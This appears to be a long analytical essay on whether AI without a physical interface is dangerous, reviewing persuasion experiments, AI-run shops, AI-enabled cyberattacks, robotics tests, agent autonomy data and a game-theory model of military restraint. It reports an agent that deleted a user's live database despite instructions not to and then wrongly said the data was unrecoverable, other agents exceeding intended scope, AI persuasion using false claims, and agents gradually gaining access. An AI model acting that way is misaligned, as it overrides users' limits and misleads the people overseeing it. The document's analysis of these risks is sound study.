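In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found that the economic evidence largely fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but asked what would follow if they were wrong. He worried more than they did about AI's dangers, which he suggested might justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

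Lee had given similar advice about power plants and factories, but Kapoor and Narayanan apply it much more widely. When computer worms began to spread over the internet, software companies improved their products, released fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't ration computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained a great deal because they could run these programs on their own systems with full access.

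An AI might supply the design for a virus, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures would also work against a human expert, and they don't depend on anyone controlling the AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Aguirre, by contrast, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because very few companies can make the necessary chips.

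Both have a point, because they describe different stages. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of scarce chips, which governments could count. Once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), other people can copy it freely and run it on far less hardware. Controls on chips might therefore delay the training of a dangerous model, but they would do little to stop it from spreading after its weights are published.

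The two strategies also conflict over whether developers should publish weights. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models because such models spread power and help defenders, but they admit that openness could make a superintelligence harder to control. Aguirre wants strict limits on publication because users can remove a published model's safeguards. A government could pay for better hospital software under either policy, but it can't both encourage and prevent the release of the most capable models.

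### Attackers, copies and defectors

Slow adoption protects a town from its own AI much better than from someone else's. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to change how it works. The delay can also help the attacker, because defenders are slow to adopt new tools too. In AI as Normal Technology, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. A waterworks that connects an AI to its pumps twenty years late may be just as late in using one to find flaws in its software.

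They name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at risk. Protecting these takes money and cooperation from many separate bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't think the American government is good at organising this. They suspect this is one reason restrictions on a few AI companies look so attractive. Still, protection doesn't require everyone to take part. If 90 of 100 waterworks secure their pumps, an attacker can poison at most ten towns, whereas anyone can get a dangerous model even if only ten of 100 developers release it.

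Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. So when a leading company holds back a model that is good at breaking into computers, it gives defenders a few months' head start. That may be long enough to repair software that someone actively maintains, but probably not to replace an ageing control system that a council hasn't budgeted for. After that, the company can no longer limit who has such a model or what they connect it to, even if it keeps holding back its own.

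A single defector matters much more if it releases a system that can spread across the world's computers and overpower anyone who resists than if it causes a local accident. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no AI will be much more capable than people who have AI too, so a rogue system would meet defenders of similar ability. But the defenders would need comparable AI in place before the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption gives some reason to doubt that they would have it. Aguirre would rather prevent anyone from building such a system, but he concedes that any AI capability, once developed, is likely to spread in the long run.

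## What AI systems have done in the physical world through people and networks

If AI capabilities eventually spread to almost anyone, as Aguirre expects, it matters a lot what an AI can do without controlling any machines. Both sides used to argue mainly from analogies, such as crime bosses in prison and a genius in the Stone Age. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and criminals provided more direct evidence by using AI systems that could only talk to people or send data over networks.

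Even the best of these systems was far from a superintelligence, and companies have since released better models than most of them used. Their successes are more reliable evidence of what AI can do than their failures, because newer systems can probably do at least as well and might succeed where these failed.

### Changing people's minds

Lee doubted that a program could talk many strangers into serious commitments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours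 preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

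The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only matched the coached debaters. Opinions moved further in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. The waterworks manager would be in much the same position if her AI adviser argued for an unusual dose and she had no way to check its reasons.

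These results count against Lee's view that strangers are poor persuaders, at least in writing. They don't test his claim that talking in person works better, and the canvassers may have been less persuasive than usual because they had to type.

Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. It also found that conversations with AI were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so an oracle that gives one short answer would probably persuade people less than one that can discuss its answer with them.

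People rarely argue with a chatbot about public policy for 14 minutes unless they are paid to, so Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their opinion.

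The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, that would have changed about 1% of votes in the first group and 21% in the second.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a lack of opportunities, but that can't fully explain it. In the first group, 40% of people never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added features that encouraged everyone to talk about economics. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of 0.36. A passing remark seems much less persuasive than an open argument.

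An AI that has to hide its purpose therefore appears to lose most of its power to persuade, which supports Lee. That finding is less reassuring about an AI that can argue openly for something that sounds reasonable. People chose what the AI would argue for in all these experiments, so the results are better evidence of what a government or company could do with a persuasive AI than of what an AI would do by itself.

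### Getting signatures and donations

A changed opinion can cause physical harm only if someone acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI models could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and e-mail address. Across two studies with 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

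Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign the petition. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported it. This matters for Lee's argument about accomplices, because an AI with a large audience might not need to change anyone's mind if it could find people who already agreed with it and get them to act.

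AI also did better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give money. In the last of the experiments with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and conversations with canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

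Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are small favours, so these trials don't show whether an AI could persuade people to break the law or work for it secretly for years. Lee's doubts about that remain reasonable. But a small action can still do a lot of harm. Typing one wrong chlorine dose takes less effort than signing a petition, and a manager who believes the figure is right has no reason to refuse.

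### Shops with an AI in charge

Some AI systems have already directed people's work. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a safety startup, let a version of Anthropic's Claude model, which they named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In its account of this first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, which lost money and let staff talk it into selling them metal cubes well below cost.

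Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went better. With newer models, better tools and a rule to check prices and delivery times, Claudius largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to ask a person before every purchase because it couldn't pay suppliers itself.

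Claudius remained easy to fool. Anthropic gave it a second AI as its chief executive and held a vote on what to call this manager. One employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius announced that the colleague had been elected chief executive. Another employee reported some thefts, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It gave up after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. People in this office manipulated the AI far more successfully than it manipulated them. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, so an AI with different training might be harder to fool.

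The experiment was small, with seven vending machines, a little over $14,000 in sales and more than 500 users, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by another version of Claude, called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff.

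Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm. When the café needed a barista, an AI advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). So an AI with a bank card and a phone line can already find people to do physical work it can't do itself.

It is less clear how much authority these systems have over the people they hire. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported the first dismissal at Andon Market, but people did much of the deciding. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and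 carried it out.

Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and it says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The workers therefore have good reason to expect their wages, whatever they think of Luna. An AI acting alone would have to earn or steal the money and find another way to convince people they would be paid.

The workers also don't always follow instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. SFGate reported that the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September.

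*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes similar trouble at a café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The AI then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The staff could prevent this because most people know that an overheated egg can explode. A worker who understood the job less well would be less likely to catch a dangerous instruction.

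These experiments support an important point made by Lee's opponents, that an AI can get physical work done without a robot by paying people. The workers don't have to be loyal to it or keep secrets. But the shops are poor evidence that an AI could run a large project against people's wishes. A company supplied the money, premises and legal authority, and the AI managers still made mistakes that a competent human would have avoided. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might manage the shop better.

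### Crowds that nobody hired

People have also acted on an AI's behalf without pay. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less often. According to the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, several OpenAI researchers were surprised by how many users demanded GPT-4o's return. The company restored access for paying customers within days.

The users' campaign and OpenAI's decision to give in were both human choices. The complaints did no physical harm, so the episode is weak evidence about whether an AI without a physical interface is harmless. It is better evidence about whether people can keep access limited, because a company may struggle to withdraw a popular model even when the model does nothing to resist. However, the account comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who are campaigning against superintelligence, and their supplement doesn't give the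 number of people who took part.

They also give two examples of AI bringing people together in one place. In one, AI models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, false information from an AI led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. They believed an announcement, as they might have if a person had made the same mistake, and none of them had agreed to help an AI. The parade is a modest example of how an AI could get people to do something without their knowing what they were helping with. It would be more worrying if somebody had chosen the place in order to hurt them.

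### Novices in a laboratory

The risk of an AI causing a catastrophe through a biology laboratory depends partly on whether it can make up for a person's lack of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, with up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, in versions without the usual safety filters.

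Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This supports Lee's view that practical work takes skills and experience that an adviser can't easily supply. Participants with AI also found it less helpful as the weeks went by, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

With so few successes, though, a trial of this size would probably not have detected a benefit even if AI had doubled the chance of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting that chance by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

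Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. Its members also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Combining the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

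The models in the trial are now well over a year old. The participants were beginners, whereas Lee's example of a catastrophe involved an AI tricking someone in a working laboratory. Trained staff already have the practical skills the beginners lacked, so the trial is weak evidence of what an AI could do with their help. It is most relevant to the danger from an unskilled person who wants to do harm and asks an AI for advice. In that case the AI would supply only information, and the person would have to decide to attack and do all the physical work.

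### Attacks over networks

Attackers don't need laboratory skills to break into a computer, and AI can do much more of that work for them. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure organisations around the world. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the targets included government and law enforcement. The FBI called the campaigns "SI-enabled", but "SI" is the American government's new term for AI in general and doesn't mean that anyone used a superintelligence.

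A few days earlier, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes the hackers' tools as agents that automate attacks. One of them, ARTEX, began as a free program for testing an organisation's defences. Ana Maria Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the FBI sees it as a sign of how attacks are changing. But people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). This fits Karnofsky's fear of people misusing a powerful tool better than the fear of an AI with aims of its own.

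The harm Skinner reports is breached computer systems and stolen data. The FBI named no victims and didn't say how many incidents there were, so its warning doesn't establish whether any of the attacks damaged machinery or injured anyone. Widespread technology failures had also disrupted American services in the preceding weeks, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults, not attackers.

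Stolen data can do serious harm without physical damage, for example by exposing a police informant. Anyone who claims that an AI without a physical interface is harmless therefore has to explain why such harm doesn't count, or limit the claim to physical harm. If attackers used an AI to open a valve over a network, the AI would have gained a physical interface, like the technician's link to the pumps at the waterworks.

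Lee expected AI to make hacking more common without threatening civilisation, and the known attacks are consistent with that. They also suggest that a dangerous tool is hard to withdraw once it has been released. ARTEX appeared in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a search of internet data from June to late November that found 8,427 exposed control pages for the program, about 90% of which first appeared after its removal. Some of these pages belong to researchers and defenders, so the figure isn't a count of attackers, but removing the original didn't stop people from using copies.

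Faster attacks also push defenders to let software act without waiting for a person. According to Constantin, the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically but still require a person to approve payments. A water company that followed this advice would let its security software cut off parts of its network at once, while its finance staff would still have to approve every payment.

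## How far businesses have connected AI systems, and what users do with permission limits

A company can easily require a person to approve every payment, but Gwern's argument implies that the company will later want to drop that rule. He published it in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so the products companies have sold since then are a fair test of whether agents outcompete tools. Anthropic has published some data on a separate question, whether people keep supervising an agent once they have one.

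### From a chat window to a company card

In November 2022, ChatGPT could only show text to the person using it. General-purpose AI systems have gained access step by step since then.

| Date | New product or use | Highest level of access |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, as a text-only service | Answers that people read |
| March 2023 | Plug-ins that connect ChatGPT to other companies' services, and a web browser | Networks |
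| October 2024 | A Claude model that operates a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing | Accounts and software |
| January 2025 | Operator, an OpenAI agent that fills in web forms and places orders | Accounts, money and software |
| 2026 | Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, with a company card and staff | Accounts, money and software |
| November 2026 | Humanoid robots that sort parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines | Machines |

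(Narrower AI systems, such as the ones in driverless taxis, had controlled machines for years.)

The companies set limits at each step. OpenAI's first browser could fetch web pages but couldn't submit forms, partly for safety, so it could look up a train but not book a seat. Less than two years later, OpenAI released Operator, which could make the booking but handed control back to the user to enter passwords and card details. Luna has its own payment card. Companies widened these limits by releasing new products, much as Gwern expected, without anyone breaking through them.

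Connecting an AI to a machine has also become easy. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted mainly for work on a computer. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the following week an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, supplied some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds the painting was remarkably good. A robot arm with a paintbrush is hardly dangerous, but the same model might be able to operate more dangerous equipment. If so, any customer with suitable equipment, and not only the model's maker, can decide to give it a physical interface.

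### Robots on trial

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well such general-purpose models control a more complicated body. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a new room, layout and lighting.

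The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Every model failed at some ordinary housework. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

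The laundry result supports Lee's view that physical work is hard to automate, but the pace of improvement doesn't support his dates. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, above every system designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the field, but it reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Three months is also a short period to project a trend from.

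Factories have moved more cautiously. WardsAuto's *Mercedes uses AI and humanoid robotics in production overhaul* describes early tests at a Mercedes-Benz site in Berlin, where humanoid robots called Apollo carried components. In January, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into its humanoids, beginning with the car industry. In July, DeepMind extended the models' control to a robot's whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

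By November, a newer Apollo robot was working on production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), it picked up loose metal brackets and put them in the right containers. One AI model tracked the whole job, and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

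If that figure refers to single brackets, the robot got one in 25 wrong. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran. Mercedes-Benz and its partners call the project a proof of concept, so the trial is good evidence that a large manufacturer wants this kind of connection and much weaker evidence that the robots are ready for ordinary production.

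The Apollo robot has a full physical interface, since no person decides where each bracket goes. It can still do little harm while it stands at a bench and handles brackets. That limit comes from the job and the workplace rather than the model, because Gemini Robotics 2.5 can also run on other robots, including one with two-fingered grippers. RAND's worry about a dangerous software update is more plausible when one model works in many kinds of robot, although there are still few of these robots.

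Someone could also talk a robot into doing harm. DeepMind has published a test of several hundred harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier DeepMind robotics model. The 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms in the factories.

### Automated laboratories

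An automated laboratory lets an AI run experiments without persuading a scientist to do each one. Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described an early example in *Nature* in 2023. Their system, Coscientist, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and write the instructions for a machine that measures out liquids. A person carried the sample plates between machines but took no part in the decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed about 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them.

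These projects partly address Pinker's and Sarah Constantin's point that even a very intelligent system has to learn from experiments. A six-hour reaction still takes six hours, but an AI with an automated laboratory can run hundreds of reactions at once without waiting for a scientist to be available. The laboratory's owner can still keep the AI's access narrow by deciding which chemicals to stock and which experiments to refuse.

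### Who uses agents, and for what

The newest uses of AI are not typical of ordinary firms. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported on in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Some of this use may be as simple as asking a chatbot to improve a letter, so presumably far fewer businesses let an AI act by itself.

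Businesses that do use agents use them most often to write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen "tool calls", the individual actions an agent takes, such as running a program, sending a message or looking something up. The calls came from thousands of customers who had built products on Anthropic's Claude models. Nearly half were for software engineering. Other fields, such as customer service, sales and finance, each accounted for no more than a few percent.

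These figures probably overstate software's share of all agents, because an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times. They also cover only one company's models. But programmers adopted agents early and are still adopting them quickly. In a later report, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic suggests that software came first because people can easily test it. A programmer can run the agent's code, see whether it works and usually restore the old version if it doesn't. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take nearly as much expertise as doing it. A check is worth doing when it prevents a loss greater than the effort it takes, which explains much of this pattern. An owner loses little by letting an agent try work that is easy to check and undo.

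Anthropic thinks even programmers give its models less autonomy than they could handle. It measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that figure then fell somewhat. The rise didn't jump when Anthropic released better models, so users' growing trust or ambition may explain part of it.

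So far, Gwern has been better at predicting what companies would sell than how quickly everyone would use it. The slow spread fits what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Many businesses may not have got round to giving AI more access, so the slow spread doesn't show that they have decided against it.

AI agents are used mostly for software work, but a mistake in the code they write can affect other sectors, because software runs the banks, the telephone network and the waterworks. Some of the agents in Anthropic's sample installed fixes in live web applications.

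### What happens to the approval button

By default, Claude Code asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users who find this tiresome can have every action approved automatically. Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience. It also compared simple tasks with complex ones, using data from its other customers' agents.

| What Anthropic measured | Lower figure for experience or complexity | Higher figure for experience or complexity |
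|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let Claude Code approve everything | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5%, among users with about 10 sessions | About 9%, among more experienced users |
| Actions with some human involvement | 87%, on the simplest tasks | 67%, on highly complex tasks |

The first row is the clearest evidence that a permission limit weakens in use. Users had to choose to remove the limit, and the most experienced users did so about twice as often as beginners. Anthropic points out that some of them may never have wanted it and took a while to set the program up as they liked.

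The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of experience. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to drop approvals from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to separate this from the effect of experience.

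People who keep the approval step rarely refuse a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying close attention, because careful and careless users could both accept 93% of requests. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a careful user might refuse that one and six others that she would rather handle differently. A careless user might refuse seven in 100 at random, and would then accept 93% of the dangerous ones.

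### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic interprets its figures to mean that users oversee an agent differently as they gain experience. In this interpretation, beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Good supervisors of people often do the same. A head chef, for example, supervises a kitchen better by walking around and tasting the sauces than by approving every cut of the knife.

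The agent may also do some of the supervising. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Users have less reason to intervene when an agent makes fewer mistakes.

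The reasons for the interruptions make this reading less convincing. Users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Someone who stops a program because it has frozen isn't really overseeing it. The increase from 5% to 9% also doesn't show that the people who stopped approving actions were the ones who started watching more closely, because Anthropic measured the two habits separately.

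When the agent stops to ask the user something, its access can widen as well as stay limited. About 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords, tokens or other access. A user with a half-finished job has a reason to say yes. Each request may be sensible, but the agent can end up with more access than anyone would have given it at the start.

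A person who only watches also has to notice the mistake in time. This is often possible with software, where a programmer may find a bad change an hour later and undo it. It would be much harder at the waterworks if the AI controlled the dosing pump. The manager could interrupt a dose that crept up over several days, but a single wrong dose might reach the pipes before she looked at the screen. Anthropic accepts that software is unusually easy to supervise and that people in other fields may change their habits more slowly or differently.

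Its results for complex tasks are worrying for the same reason. Human involvement was lowest on the tasks with the most steps, where approving each step is least practical. This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier calculation about delay. Complex tasks may also come mainly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway.

Across all the tool calls in the sample, Anthropic estimated that:

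- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule of human approval
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example because the agent sent an e-mail to a customer

Claude classified the actions because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting most of the data. The researchers' checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. The 73% figure is therefore probably too high. On the other hand, some customers may review an agent's work in ways Anthropic can't see.

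Most agents probably do nothing very dangerous, but 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions is still about 8,000 that nobody could undo. How much these matter depends on the action, since an unwanted e-mail is usually a nuisance while a wrong payment can be serious. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it, for example if an agent shuts down a hospital's booking system for an afternoon.

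A few of the actions involved physical danger. Claude scored each action's risk from 1 to 10, and one group, moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, averaged 4.8. The agents in this group mostly followed explicit human instructions and averaged 2.9 out of 10 for autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether any real chemicals moved, since some customers use its models in simulations and tests. Dangerous actions with high autonomy were rare, and Anthropic suspects many of those were security tests.

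Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the 93% acceptance rate gives some independent reason to agree, since a rule that produces thousands of careless approvals doesn't protect anyone. The evidence against individual approvals is fairly strong for software, but there is much weaker evidence that watching agents is an adequate replacement, and hardly any for machines.

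### After an accident

Agents have already damaged things that their users gave them access to. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no changes, it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data.

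Replit afterwards narrowed the agent's access, in line with the principle of least privilege. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically. Lemkin's original limit was only an instruction, which the agent was able to break. With separate databases, an agent that ignores the same instruction while working on a test version should have no live data to delete.

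Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents with its own agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate versions of a program's code, from a shared server. Another copied an engineer's log-in token to an internal group of computers, where other people might have been able to use it. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user intended.

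The engineers' vague instructions were part of the problem. In an example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on his own computer. The agent chose the broader meaning and issued a command to delete the shared ones. A user in a hurry might well have approved the command, because it looked like what he had asked for.

Anthropic responded by having software block actions like these, which gave users who were tired of approving everything an alternative to dropping all the checks. This narrows what an agent can do by itself, but it also makes it easier to leave one running unwatched. Another AI does much of the checking, and it may share the agent's blind spots, a risk that Catalini and colleagues described.

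After the accidents, both companies limited a specific kind of action and kept selling their agents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn this way, and it worked tolerably well here because the damage was small or repairable. Lemkin, for example, got his records back. But if a town connected an agent to its dosing pump and waited for an accident to show which limits it needed, someone might be poisoned first. The town would need to fit the smaller pump before connecting the agent.

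## What governments have connected AI systems to, and what they have ruled out

Governments often have to consider their rivals when they limit what AI can control, whereas a town can fit a smaller pump whatever the next town does. An army that keeps AI away from its weapons may have to fight one that doesn't. How much this matters depends on what a government would gain by connecting AI to its weapons while its rival held back.

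### Two games

Suppose two countries each choose whether to connect AI to something, such as their weapons, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows scores for the results in two situations, and higher scores are better.

| What the countries do | If connecting alone wins | If connecting endangers its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one connects | 4 for that country, 1 for the other | 3 for that country, 1 for the other |
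| Both connect | 2 each | 2 each |

If a country wins by being the only one to connect, each country does better by connecting, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival connects. So both connect and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If connecting endangers its owner, a country whose rival holds back should hold back too, since 4 is better than 3. It should still connect if it expects its rival to. This is a stag hunt, and it can end either way. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and connecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above a half, so restraint lasts as long as each country trusts the other that much. (The exact threshold depends on the scores.)

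In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by connecting even if it is certain that its rival won't, so trust alone doesn't solve the problem. Both countries can still hold back if they face the same choice every year and can see what the other did. A country that connects first gains one point that year, but loses one point in every later year if its rival responds by connecting too. This threat deters a country only if its rival would notice, so inspection matters most where a country would gain by connecting while its rival holds back.

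### The American military

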